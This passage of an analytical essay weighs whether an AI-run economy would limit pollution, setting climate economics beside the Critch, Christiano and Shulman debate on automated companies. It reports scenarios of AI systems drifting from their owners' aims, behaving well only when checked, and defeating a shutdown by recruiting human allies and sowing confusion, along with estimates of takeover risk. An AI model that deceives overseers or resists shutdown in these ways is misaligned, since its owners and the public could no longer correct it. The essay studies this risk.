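The most doubtful assumption is that a single planner chooses consumption and safety for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their policy conclusions hold only if policy is optimal, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people may fail to coordinate. A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft objects on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that fear of losing to a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Extinction risk is also an externality, like the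 harm from a driver's exhaust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Growiec and Prettner model a single decision-maker because they expect one AI eventually to dominate the others, since software can copy itself perfectly and small advantages compound. Critch's production web has no dominant AI, so a single decision-maker's values would be irrelevant there.

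Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the planner with two profit-seeking firms that develop AI. Each firm chooses how fast to go, and both face the same risk of disaster once the leader outpaces safety measures. The firms race when the risk is low, keep to the pace of safety when it is high, even without government intervention, and may do either in between. But the risk has to be large to restrain them. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and keeping pace with safety would raise them by 5%. Even if the firms coordinated, they would do better to race unless the risk of disaster exceeded 5% a year, which is fifty times the present risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, since its players keep racing even when a disaster that would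 hit them all equally becomes more likely.

Both models describe the race to build AI, so they apply to pollution only by analogy. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because the disaster would permanently end their own profits, and this reason bears directly on an AI-run economy. Human extinction would end the profits of any company that needed human workers or customers. Firms that sold only to one another and needed no human workers would keep their profits, and with nothing to lose, they would race at any level of risk. So whether self-interested competitors hold back depends on whether they need living people, unless an owner or a government gives them another reason to stop.

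## The view that human need was never what limited climate damage

Nearly every polluting company needs living people as workers and customers, yet greenhouse gas emissions have risen for most of the past two centuries. One reading is that needing people never restrained pollution much. On this view, physics and engineering, rather than human dependence, keep climate damage short of extinction, so the argument about AI has a false premise.

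### The share of the damage that returns to the emitter

Economists measure the harm from carbon dioxide by its social cost, the money value of all the damage one more tonne does worldwide. Estimates vary widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency began using $190 a tonne in 2022. An emitter that looks after only itself ignores most of this damage because it falls on others.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how much a country would ignore. Suppose damage falls on countries in proportion to their output. A country that produces a fraction θ of world output then suffers a fraction θ of the damage from each tonne it emits. If γ is the social cost, the country gains from avoiding a tonne only when doing so costs less than

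τ = θγ

Ten equal countries, each acting alone, would therefore put a tenth of the full price on carbon. Real countries differ in size, and Nordhaus calculates a world average of about 12% of the full price.

The same formula applies to individuals. For someone of average income, θ is about one in eight billion. If that person emits 10 tonnes a year, they do $1,900 of damage at the agency's figure and bear about a forty-thousandth of a cent of it. Someone a thousand times as exposed would still bear only a fortieth of a cent, which is too little to make anyone give up a car.

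Companies do far more damage and still suffer little of it themselves. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025), in *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, multiplied the direct emissions of some 15,000 listed firms by $190 a tonne. The damage averaged 44% of operating profits, although a few heavy polluters pull the average up and most of the emissions figures are estimates. If a firm at that average were so large that it produced a thousandth of world output, and it suffered the same share of the damage it caused, the harm to it would equal 0.044% of its profits. The oil company Chevron is an extreme case. Callahan and Mankin, in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, link its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, to between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of losses from extreme heat since 1991. If Chevron had borne a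 thousandth of those losses, it would have lost at most $3.6 billion over about three decades.

Large countries recover more of the benefit when they cut emissions. Ricke, Drouet and colleagues (2018), in *Country-level social cost of carbon*, estimate that 21% of the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide falls on India, 11% on the United States and about 6% on China. In their central case, Russia, Canada and northern Europe gain from a little more warming, though under other assumptions every country loses. If exposure to damage drove climate policy, India and the United States would lead and the cold countries would lag, but the researchers observe the reverse, according to Physics World's *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers*.

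Even if a country bears only a small share of the damage from its emissions, that share can justify deep cuts if the total damage is large enough. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) estimates the worldwide cost of each tonne emitted at $1,367, of which $226 falls on the United States and $216 on the European Union. Those amounts are only 17% and 16% of the total, but they exceed the cost of avoiding most emissions. The United States would gain by decarbonizing 86% of its economy even if no other country did anything, and the European Union by decarbonizing 84%.

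The result depends on an unusually high estimate of the damage. Most studies compare a country's output in hot and cold years. Bilal and Känzig use swings in the average temperature of the whole planet, which track storms, droughts and heatwaves more closely. The conventional method puts the damage at $22 a tonne for the United States and $28 for the European Union. Those figures would justify decarbonizing only about 30% of either economy. Bilal and Känzig advise some caution because their margins of error are wide. They also treat the European Union as a single decision-maker with the same costs as the United States.

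Governments can also pool their shares of the damage by setting a joint carbon price. Two countries that do this count the damage to both, and if every country joined, the group would count all of it. But each new member raises the joint price, so a country gains more by leaving and letting the others pay. In Nordhaus's model, voluntary groups stop growing at two or three countries. He proposes a club that charges a tariff on imports from non-members, and he calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring most countries in at carbon prices up to $50 a tonne.

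The externality argument therefore refutes the idea that a polluter restrains itself out of self-interest. It is a weaker objection to deliberate feedback, which works mainly through governments, and it doesn't apply to automatic feedback. For example, a roofing crew that goes home in the heat produces less whether or not its own emissions caused the heat.

### Late harm, and who suffers it

Most emitters live to feel the warming they cause, so the common sceptical argument that the harm comes decades after the emissions, when the people responsible have retired or died, is only partly true. *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming increases* (Zickfeld and Herrington, 2015) discusses an estimate that a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly a decade's emissions at today's rate, produces its peak warming after about ten years. In the paper's own simulations,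 the peak came after 31 years for a pulse of 1,000 billion tonnes and after 785 years for one of 5,000 billion tonnes. But even with the 1,000-billion-tonne pulse, 93% of the peak warming arrived within a decade.

The people who cause emissions don't live to feel most of the harm, because the warming lasts for centuries. Seas rise even more slowly. In *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead (2022) expects them to rise by about 75 centimetres this century under current policy, and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. Warming also becomes severe only after emissions have accumulated for many years. By then, the economy has built power stations and oil fields meant to run for another twenty to forty years.

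The harm also falls hardest on people with little say over emissions. The World Inequality Report's *Climate, a Capital Problem* (2026) attributes the emissions of companies to the people who own them. By that count the richest 1% account for 41% of emissions and the poorest half of humanity for 3%. The poorest half could meanwhile suffer up to 75% of climate losses by 2050, measured relative to what people earn and own. A flood can wipe out a poor family's savings, while a rich one has insurance, other assets and somewhere else to go. (The ownership figures cover only about 60% of global emissions, and they assign none of a factory's pollution to its customers.)

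This explains why moderate damage has produced so little restraint, but the opening argument concerns damage that eventually reaches everyone. Insurance and a second home protect an investor from a flood, but they would be worth little on a planet without harvests. The people who own and govern would at some point have to act for their own sake. The carbon dioxide already in the air would still be there when they did, so if they waited until they were suffering themselves, warming would stop at a much higher temperature than if they had acted when the harvests of the poor first failed.

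### Physical limits on the warming

Some of the limit owes nothing to anyone's motives. Carbon dioxide traps less extra heat the more of it there already is, so each doubling of its concentration adds about the same warming:

ΔT = S log₂(C / C₀)

C is the concentration, C₀ is the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million, and S is the climate sensitivity. If S is 3°C, the IPCC's best estimate, raising the concentration from 280 to 560 parts per million eventually warms the planet by 3°C. Another 3°C of warming requires an increase twice as large, from 560 to 1,120.

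The logarithm offers less protection than this suggests. Zickfeld and Herrington note that carbon dioxide declines more slowly after a larger pulse, so more of each tonne stays in the air as emissions mount. Over the range that climate models usually explore, this roughly cancels the effect of the logarithm, and warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. That is why UNEP can give a single figure, 0.1°C, for the warming from five more years of emissions at the current rate. A logarithm also has no upper limit, so any ceiling on warming comes from how much carbon people can burn.

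Older studies assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion tonnes of carbon remained in fossil fuels, mostly as coal. Halstead argues that companies could never extract most of it, and cites estimates that 1 to 3 trillion tonnes are recoverable. He calculates that burning all the recoverable carbon would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C.

The change matters most for the runaway greenhouse, the one climate process that could plausibly kill everybody directly. In a runaway, heat evaporates seawater and the vapour traps more heat, until the oceans are gone. Halstead reports that in models, a runaway starts only at 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide or more. On the extreme assumption that none of it leaves the air, each trillion tonnes of carbon adds about 470 parts per million. Three trillion tonnes would then raise the concentration from today's level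 of roughly 430 to about 1,800, well short of the threshold, whereas 10 trillion would have raised it past 5,000.

Halstead struggles to get the direct risk of extinction above 1 in 100,000 for all future time. A commenter on *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report* broadly agrees that humanity would survive, but doubts that this sort of reasoning can support more than 99.9% confidence and still worries about runaway warming. There is some reason to worry even without a runaway, because the break-up of low clouds that Kemp and colleagues describe could add 8°C to about 5°C of earlier warming. Halstead puts the trigger at around 1,200 parts per million. If a little over half of the carbon stayed in the air, reaching that level would take most of the recoverable fuel on the high estimate, which makes it difficult but not impossible. Halstead points out that the Earth has several times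 been at least 17°C warmer without a runaway that killed all life, but humans did not exist then, so those periods don't show whether we could survive such heat.

The physical case against a dead planet is therefore much stronger than the case against warming of 7°C or 13°C. UNEP's projection of 2.8°C assumes that most of the fossil fuel stays in the ground, and there is no geological reason why it would.

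### How clean energy became cheap

The sceptic attributes the shift to clean energy to price, since buyers can choose the cheaper option whatever they think about the climate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues say that renewables now cost less than fossil fuels. According to the World Inequality Report, investors in 2025 put about $2.2 trillion into clean energy, including grids and storage, and $1.1 trillion into fossil fuels.

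The best reply is that concern about the climate helped to make solar panels cheap. Solar power once cost far more than coal power, so governments had to create demand for it. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, which named climate protection among its aims, made grid companies buy solar and wind power at a high fixed price for twenty years. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet this demand and learned to make panels for less, which attracted customers who needed less subsidy. Governments also wanted industrial jobs and independence from imported fuel, and engineers would presumably have improved the panels somewhat without government support, so no one can say how much of the fall in price would have happened anyway.

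Halstead, whose physical limits are the sceptic's best evidence, doesn't side with the sceptic here. He credits both technology and policy for the improved outlook, and calls climate change a great illustration of what society can do when enough people are motivated. In 2022 he put the most likely warming under current policy at 2.7°C, where 4°C had once seemed likely, and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%, down from more than 10%. (Part of the improvement comes from a better understanding of the climate.)

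Bilal and Känzig's calculation gives a rough idea of how far price alone would reduce emissions. Based on a 2021 estimate of the cost of cutting emissions in the United States, decarbonizing 23% of the economy would pay for itself even if warming did no harm. Going further, up to 86%, is worthwhile only if the damage from warming is counted. Technology has probably raised the 23% since 2021, but the costliest cuts remain expensive, and capturing carbon dioxide from the air costs more than $240 a tonne. Cheap clean power can reduce emissions a long way but not to zero, and warming continues until emissions reach zero.

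Deliberate feedback, then, seems to have caused part of the reduction in climate damage that the sceptic credits to technology. Unusually, its results outlast the concern that prompted it. Solar panels would still be cheap if every voter stopped caring about the climate tomorrow.

### The post-growth view

Post-growth economists, another group of critics, agree that human need doesn't limit pollution, but they are much more pessimistic about what follows. They think rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim directly at wellbeing within environmental limits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that the present economy is itself misaligned with human beings. It has crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries" that researchers use to define safe conditions for humanity, while billions of people still lack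 essentials. Cheap renewables strengthen this argument, because societies keep burning fossil fuels even though they have an affordable way to stop. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to economic structures, misinformation and vested interests.

An AI built in such an economy would, on this account, learn to pursue the same growth faster. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that efficiency would save the environment, because of the rebound effect, in which a factory that needs less energy for each product tends to make more products. If AI made the economy grow explosively, they expect the added output to outweigh any savings, with possibly catastrophic results. On this view, an AI-run economy would differ from a human-run one in speed and scale, but AI wouldn't have removed a restraint on pollution, because human need never provided one.

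The planetary boundaries mark the edge of a zone that researchers consider safe. Crossing seven of them shows that the economy takes large risks with human welfare, but not that it would keep polluting as the planet became unlivable. Emissions have also grown about half as fast since 2016 as in the preceding quarter-century, while the world economy has kept expanding. This slowdown isn't enough to stop the warming, but it is more than one would expect from an economy with no restraint at all.

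O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on energy and materials, taxes on environmental damage, citizens' assemblies, and public or cooperative ownership of AI companies. These remedies support the same conclusion, because each is a form of deliberate feedback that requires people who can still impose rules on the economy. Post-growth economists think people use that power badly at present, but their programme would be impossible without it.

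### An economy without people, if the view is right

If the sceptics are right that human need has done little to limit climate damage, removing people from the economy would change the outlook for carbon dioxide less than the opening argument suggests. Warming would still rise only with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, coal would still be finite, and an economy run by AI would inherit cheap solar panels. It would still have less reason to finish decarbonizing. On Bilal and Känzig's cost curve, an economy that lost nothing from warming would stop at 23% decarbonized, though storms and heat might damage machines too.

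The limit on fossil carbon could also rise, because the amount of recoverable fuel depends on mining technology. Halstead thinks that burning all the recoverable fuel would take large advances in coal extraction and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy. He reasonably considers that combination implausible, but an automated mining industry might achieve the advances in extraction. An economy growing at the 20–30% a year that Growiec and Prettner suggest might also create demand for every available source of energy.

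More importantly, the physical limits apply only to carbon dioxide. They don't restrict how much farmland an industry can cover, how much fresh water it can divert or what poisons it can release. Clean energy doesn't prevent these harms and could make some worse, since solar farms displace crops and cheap power can run more mines. Nearly all the energy that industry uses also ends up as waste heat, whatever its source. Halstead's figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on how much carbon is in the ground and how the climate responds to it, so it doesn't cover the other ways an economy could change the planet. Those changes would remain survivable only if the machines had no use for going further, or if someone with power over them had a reason to stop them.

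## The view that human owners and governments would keep an AI economy in check

People would have a reason to limit pollution for as long as they needed air, water and harvests, and they would start out with the power to do it. Shareholders would own the companies in an AI-run economy, and those shareholders would live under governments. If the machines did what these people told them, people could have them keep the planet livable even if the machines didn't need it to be. For example, a mine run by robots doesn't need drinking water, but an owner who drinks from an aquifer could tell the robots to leave it alone.

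On this view, human owners and governments would deliberately limit pollution, and machines would carry out their orders. This would work even if pollution did the machines no harm, so it would not matter that they could operate in poisoned air. The argument that an AI economy would lack a limit on pollution would then fail, because it assumes that people lose the power to intervene.

Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman defended this view in 2021, in a long exchange with Critch below Critch's story of the production web. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback. Shulman was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both were willing to suppose that companies would be fully automated and compete hard, but they couldn't see how the owners would end up dead unless the machines had stopped working for those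 owners.

### Why the owners run out of oxygen

In Critch's story, new factories keep going up while the land, water and oxygen that people need run out. Christiano asked why the machines, if they work for shareholders who are desperately short of food and oxygen, wouldn't put the same industrial effort into supplying them. He could think of two explanations. The automated chief executives might have handed their companies to successors that didn't care about the shareholders, which would be a plain failure of alignment. Or the chief executives might want to help but fear that rivals would overtake them. In that case, he asked what the company would be giving up, since it could accumulate resources as fast as its rivals and still let its owners decide how to use them.

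He also asked why a loyal chief executive wouldn't tell its board where things were heading. Another reader added that many such executives, each reasoning the same way independently, would propose a deal to slow down and find others doing the same.

A third reader doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Managers are supposed to maximise the value of the shares, which can be bad for the people who hold them, as in Scott Alexander's example of the company that destroys South America. This objection is a fair warning about what to write into a machine's instructions, but a weaker answer to Christiano, because shareholders with obedient machines could change the instructions once they noticed the mistake.

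### The price of keeping people alive

Critch replied that companies that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat companies that also have other aims. Christiano thought they would win so slowly that it hardly mattered. In his example, owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half.

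The simplest assumptions give a smaller loss. Let every owner earn the same rate of return, and let each owner's wealth grow in proportion to the fraction reinvested. When the whole economy has grown by a factor G, the low saver's share equals its original size multiplied by

G^(0.95/0.99 − 1)

With G at 10,000, the multiplier is 0.69, so the share falls by about a third. Halving it would take growth of about 28 million-fold. Christiano didn't state his assumptions, but the share would fall by half if the owners spent 1% and 5% of everything they own, rather than of their income, in each of 17 rounds of growth. On the simpler assumptions, the low saver still ends up about 6,900 times richer. At 30% growth a year, the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner suggest, 10,000-fold growth would take about 31 years if it compounds continuously and about 35 if it compounds once a year.

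The 5% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If human needs took half of the owner's income, the share would shrink to about 1% of its original size. But spending on human needs may not grow with the economy, since people don't eat much more in a richer world. An owner who pays a fixed sum, equal at the start to 5% of income, never falls more than 5% behind a rival who reinvests everything.

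Christiano considered the consumption needed to keep people safe quite low, and Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. That may be true of food and shelter but not of keeping the planet livable, because much of that expense would be output companies give up from mines they don't dig under farmland or factories they don't build because they would release too much heat. This expense could grow along with the industry, and neither Christiano nor Critch estimated it.

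Christiano also relied on an older argument by Shulman about colonising space. A civilisation that wants to create happy lives can spread almost exactly as fast as one that wants only to spread. Its probes need to carry just a few extra instructions, and it loses so little speed because they can wait to create the happy lives until the race is over. But people on Earth need breathable air while the economy is growing, so the machines working for human owners would have to protect the air throughout.

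Critch objected that a small handicap might matter more in the early years, when companies and countries are racing. Christiano answered that taxes already move far more money from high savers to low savers than his example requires. He thought countries with low taxes might gain ground, but more slowly than wars typically redistribute property. He saw the danger in war and insecure property rights, and wanted people to think about treaties that could prevent such conflicts.

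### Loyalty that wears away

Most of Critch's reply concerned the machines' loyalty. His main example was a board that tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in. The boards fail to agree that they will all keep meeting, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle. The companies do agree on simple aims, such as producing more, but aims that are harder to express, such as safeguarding what people value, lose out in one bargain after another.

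Christiano wouldn't call such a chief executive aligned. For him, standard examples of what alignment research is meant to prevent include a machine that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want, and one that behaves well only when somebody can check.

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. A system that kept 99.99% of its alignment at each step would have about half of it left after 7,000 steps and practically none after a million, if the errors accumulated and nobody corrected them. Regular board meetings would be a chance to correct them, so competitive pressure on boards to give up those meetings matters a great deal.

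One reader suggested that who is right depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a single team could do it in a couple of days, the machine was only slightly misaligned, and Critch is right to blame the boards' haste. If it takes a large part of the effort it took to train the machine, Christiano is right that the machine itself is the problem.

Christiano kept asking why the companies that cared least about people would come out ahead. Critch answered with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares only about efficiency develops in the first culture and makes it more productive, in steps too small to alarm either culture's leaders. By the time the first culture threatens to dominate the second, the first culture's leaders can't suppress the faction, and the second culture allows a similar faction to grow in order to keep up. The two factions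 then cooperate with each other better than their host cultures do. For this last step, Critch drew on a suggestion by the writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values find it easier to coordinate.

Christiano considered two imaginary industries, American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold it, and selling it would also be better for America. He saw no reason for the two industries to join together against the two countries. Critch replied that automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both gained. But companies loyal to their owners could make the same deal, so it doesn't explain why disloyal companies would outcompete them.

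### Nuclear war or climate change as the precedent

Even companies whose machines cared a good deal about people could ruin the planet together. One reader imagined two AI systems that give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources, and that compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. This is easier to see with many systems than with two. Suppose n companies each gain g by polluting and together do harm h to humanity. One company adds only h/n to the harm, so it pollutes if

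0.1g > 0.9h/n

or, rearranged, if n is greater than 9h/g. If the total harm were a thousand times one company's gain, any number of companies above 9,000 would be enough. All of them would pollute, and all would be far worse off by their own standards than if none had. The reader who proposed the example had doubts about it, because systems that bargained so badly would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

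This is the externality problem again, and the usual solution is for a government to set one rule for everybody. Shulman thought governments would do this. In 2021 the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China's more than $14 trillion, and these powers dominated AI and computing even more. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, the leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. They could then force a slowdown, and could give up a good deal of growth while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

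Shulman thinks governments' motive for controlling AI would resemble the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other. A few governments can avoid a nuclear war between them if they want to survive, whereas cutting emissions at the best time for the whole world takes a concern for strangers and future generations that governments mostly lack. In Nordhaus's model of climate agreements, voluntary groups of countries stop growing at two or three members, far too few to control the world's emissions. That many might be enough to control advanced AI, if Shulman is right about how concentrated it is.

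But the deaths in Critch's story come gradually, much as climate damage does. Farmland and water dwindle over years, and there is no particular day on which a leader must act or die. Shulman's comparison therefore depends on advisers being able to forecast where the decline leads, and on leaders believing them. It also depends on how soon the deaths are expected. A seventy-five-year-old president who hears that the air will become unbreathable in thirty years will probably not live to see it, so the decision is more like one about climate change than one about nuclear war.

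Another reader made the same two comparisons and was hopeful about the nuclear one. This reader argued that a series of worsening AI accidents would frighten governments into caution, and that the many near misses of the Cold War suggest something pushes leaders away from the worst outcome. Pollution could give similar warnings, such as a poisoned river or a region where crops fail. In Critch's story of the two cultures, though, each step is too small to bring the leaders together.

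Another objection was that leaders might trust an AI system's forecasts of disaster because it was good at everything else. In the example given, military AI systems make hair-trigger commitments, assure their governments in good faith that these are safe, and start a war that nobody can stop. Shulman found it implausible that governments would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that incompetent. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with loyal advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Overall, he judged that aligning each system reasonably well with the people it works for would remove well over half of the risk.

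Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the two countries would avoid a race to the bottom, but Shulman gave no percentage. Critch's own estimates were at least 10% for such a race ending in extinction and at most about 3% for a single AI system or group taking over the world. His 2024 estimate of 35% was for a slightly different event, extinction through loss of control, but he had clearly become much more worried about outright disobedience, the danger that Christiano and Shulman had stressed.

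### Whether anyone could act in time

Shulman acknowledged that his argument would fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before those powers could prevent it. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that an AI able to make bioweapons that would kill most people is on a level with the superpowers in a system of mutually assured destruction. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring in this case because deterrence works between governments when each has a population to lose. Deterring a machine immune to the disease it threatened to release would require a different threat, such as cutting off its power supply.

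Readers of Critch's 2024 essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, also discussed this exception. One thought it would be fairly easy to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself out of control if people were scared enough, and that they probably would be. Another replied that the heads of the major AI companies were excited about such self-improvement and aiming for it. A third thought fear would not be enough, because better algorithms and hardware would let home computers run dangerous systems within ten years, and governments would then have to confiscate private machines and inspect one another's secret military sites. Such an agreement would be much harder to reach than the one between a few great powers that Shulman had in mind. The second reader answered that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances.

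One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction. The reader concluded that these people would still need to agree that extinction is coming and on what would stop it, but that AI could help them with both. If people gave up control gradually, they might also have many years to use that help.

Critch wants to protect industries that serve people. His plan treats humanity as a special interest group that should capture its regulators, as industries sometimes do, and he expects the protected businesses to do much of the lobbying. He thinks this would achieve more than technical research or legislation alone. One reader countered that machine industries can grow so much faster than human ones that anything specific to people would soon be too small to matter. On that view, people survive only if the machines use some of their power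 to help them, so the outcome still depends on alignment.

By November 2026, Christiano doubted that alignment would be ready. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system. These doubts are consistent with his 2021 claim that owners would be safe if their machines served them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world a decade earlier, apart from the timing.

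He is now pessimistic about warnings as well. He told Patel that present methods of assessing and governing AI are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his account of how a shutdown might fail. An AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other, until the public couldn't tell whether the AI, a technology company or the government was to blame. This would be the opposite of the situation Shulman describes, in which leaders hear the truth from loyal advisers.

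In a lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano said that many people might die soon after a takeover "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment". Critch's story ends the same way. Christiano's machines have goals of their own and have overpowered people, whereas Critch's companies reach that outcome through a long series of decisions that their boards approved.

Both men now want AI developers to hold back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano as saying of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". He wants them to secure their systems first, because anyone who steals a powerful model can carry on while its makers pause. This risk gives every developer a reason not to be the only one that stops, as with Critch's boards.

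Some developers have begun to ask for a common slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies must improve their models more slowly. He called for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Ferguson (2026) writes in *AIpocalypse Now* that nearly everyone suddenly agreed with him. The boards in Critch's story also wish that everyone would slow down, so this agreement is not evidence against Critch, though a slowdown that rivals kept to would be.

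## How far climate damage to people reduces emissions

Warming can also reduce emissions without any owner or government acting, because it destroys some of the economic output that produces them. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how much output each degree of warming destroys, and estimates of that differ more than tenfold.

### The loop in a climate-economy model

The economist William Nordhaus built the best-known model of this process, DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy), in the early 1990s and has revised it many times since. Each round of the calculation starts with the output that workers, machines and technology produce. The model multiplies this output by the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar, then subtracts the emissions that society pays to avoid. It then calculates how much of the carbon stays in the air and how far the planet warms. Finally, the damage function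 turns the warming into a loss of output, which *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes as closing the loop.

In DICE, climate damage reduces emissions indirectly. The model calculates emissions from output before subtracting the damage, so damage in a given year does not change that year's emissions. But the damage leaves less money to invest, so in later years the economy has fewer factories and machines, and emits less, than it would have otherwise.

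Nordhaus's 2018 damage function is

D = 0.00227 × ΔT²

D is the share of output lost and ΔT is the warming since pre-industrial times. Warming of 3°C reduces output by about 2%, and 6°C reduces it by about 8%. These losses would come out of a much larger future economy. If output grew by 2% a year for 75 years, it would reach 4.4 times today's level, and damage of 2% would reduce that to 4.3 times. Losses on this scale would hardly affect emissions.

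Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, reject such figures as unscientific. They object that the formula leaves out tipping points, at which an ice sheet or an ocean current shifts into a different state, and that the studies behind it assume that climate change won't affect indoor work. They also find that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse, however much damage a user enters. Such a model can't show what the feedback would do in the extreme cases that matter most for human survival.

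Other damage functions are steeper. Bjordal, Storelvmo and Smith (2021), in *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change*, compare an older Nordhaus formula, which cuts productivity by 9.3% at 6°C, with one by Howard and Sterner, which cuts it by 26.5%. They also point out that warming can raise emissions, since a country that gains from it will consume and emit more. In their projections, Russia gains under every scenario, while India and Sudan always lose.

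### An estimate of the feedback

Woodard, Davis and Randerson (2019), in *Economic carbon cycle feedbacks may offset additional warming from natural feedbacks*, set out to measure the whole effect. They started from the Kaya identity, which splits fossil fuel emissions into four factors:

F = P × (G/P) × (E/G) × (F/E)

F is carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, P is population, G is world output and E is energy use. The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except F. It is useful because warming affects each factor differently. Heat kills people, which lowers P. It damages crops and buildings and slows workers, which lowers output per person. It also changes how much energy people use for heating and cooling, and makes power stations and transmission lines less efficient, so each unit of useful energy takes more fuel.

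Woodard and colleagues took the relationship between temperature and each factor from earlier research. They put these relationships into a simple model of the carbon in the air, land and oceans, and ran it on a scenario of very high emissions, of the kind that Kemp and colleagues concede now looks unlikely. By 2100, warming had cut world output in the model by 22%. The lower output alone reduced total fossil emissions by 304 billion tonnes of carbon, or 14%. Less efficient power stations and grids added back 24 billion tonnes, leaving a net cut of about 13% this century. Deaths and changes in heating and cooling made very little difference.

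The economic feedback lowered atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2100 by 104 parts per million and the planet's temperature by about 0.32°C. But warming also makes land and oceans absorb less carbon, and in the same model this natural feedback added 92 parts per million. The loss of more than a fifth of the world's output therefore did little more than offset the carbon that soils, plants and seawater no longer absorbed.

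The size of the economic feedback is very uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, it could remove as much as 235 parts per million or add 3. With the damage function from DICE, it adds slightly to the warming. In ENVISAGE, an earlier model that covered fewer kinds of damage, the cut in emissions was 4.7%. Woodard and colleagues' model also uses a single global average, so it can't show whether the output lost to warming is the most polluting output.

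### Larger damage estimates, and a retraction

The 22% loss comes from a 2015 study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, who compared countries' growth in hotter and cooler years. Such studies find large losses by 2100 only if they assume that a hot year permanently lowers a country's growth. Later work tested how long the effect lasts, and its method, applied to the same kind of data, gives a loss of 2–3% of output per degree of warming. If that is right, the feedback is much weaker than Woodard and colleagues' central estimate.

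By contrast, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) estimates from data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 that a 1°C jump in global temperature would reduce output per head by 14% six years later, with a margin of error from 6% to 22%. A permanent rise of 1°C would reduce it by more than 20%. About half of the effect comes from extreme heat, drought, wind and rain. The paper's estimate underlies Bilal and Känzig's figures for the United States and the European Union, which made a case for those economies to decarbonize alone.

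Bilal and Känzig project that if the planet warms by another 2°C by 2100, output per head will be 53% lower than without that warming. It could still be higher than today's, because the economy would also be growing. The estimate has risen sharply from the 12% per degree they gave in a November 2024 version of the same paper. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the work in 2026. Its main weakness is that there is only one global temperature each year, so anything else that hurt the world economy in warm years could distort the result. They control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and get similar results when they leave out El Niño years and volcanic eruptions. They still have to assume that the economy responds to large, permanent warming as it does to small, temporary changes in temperature.

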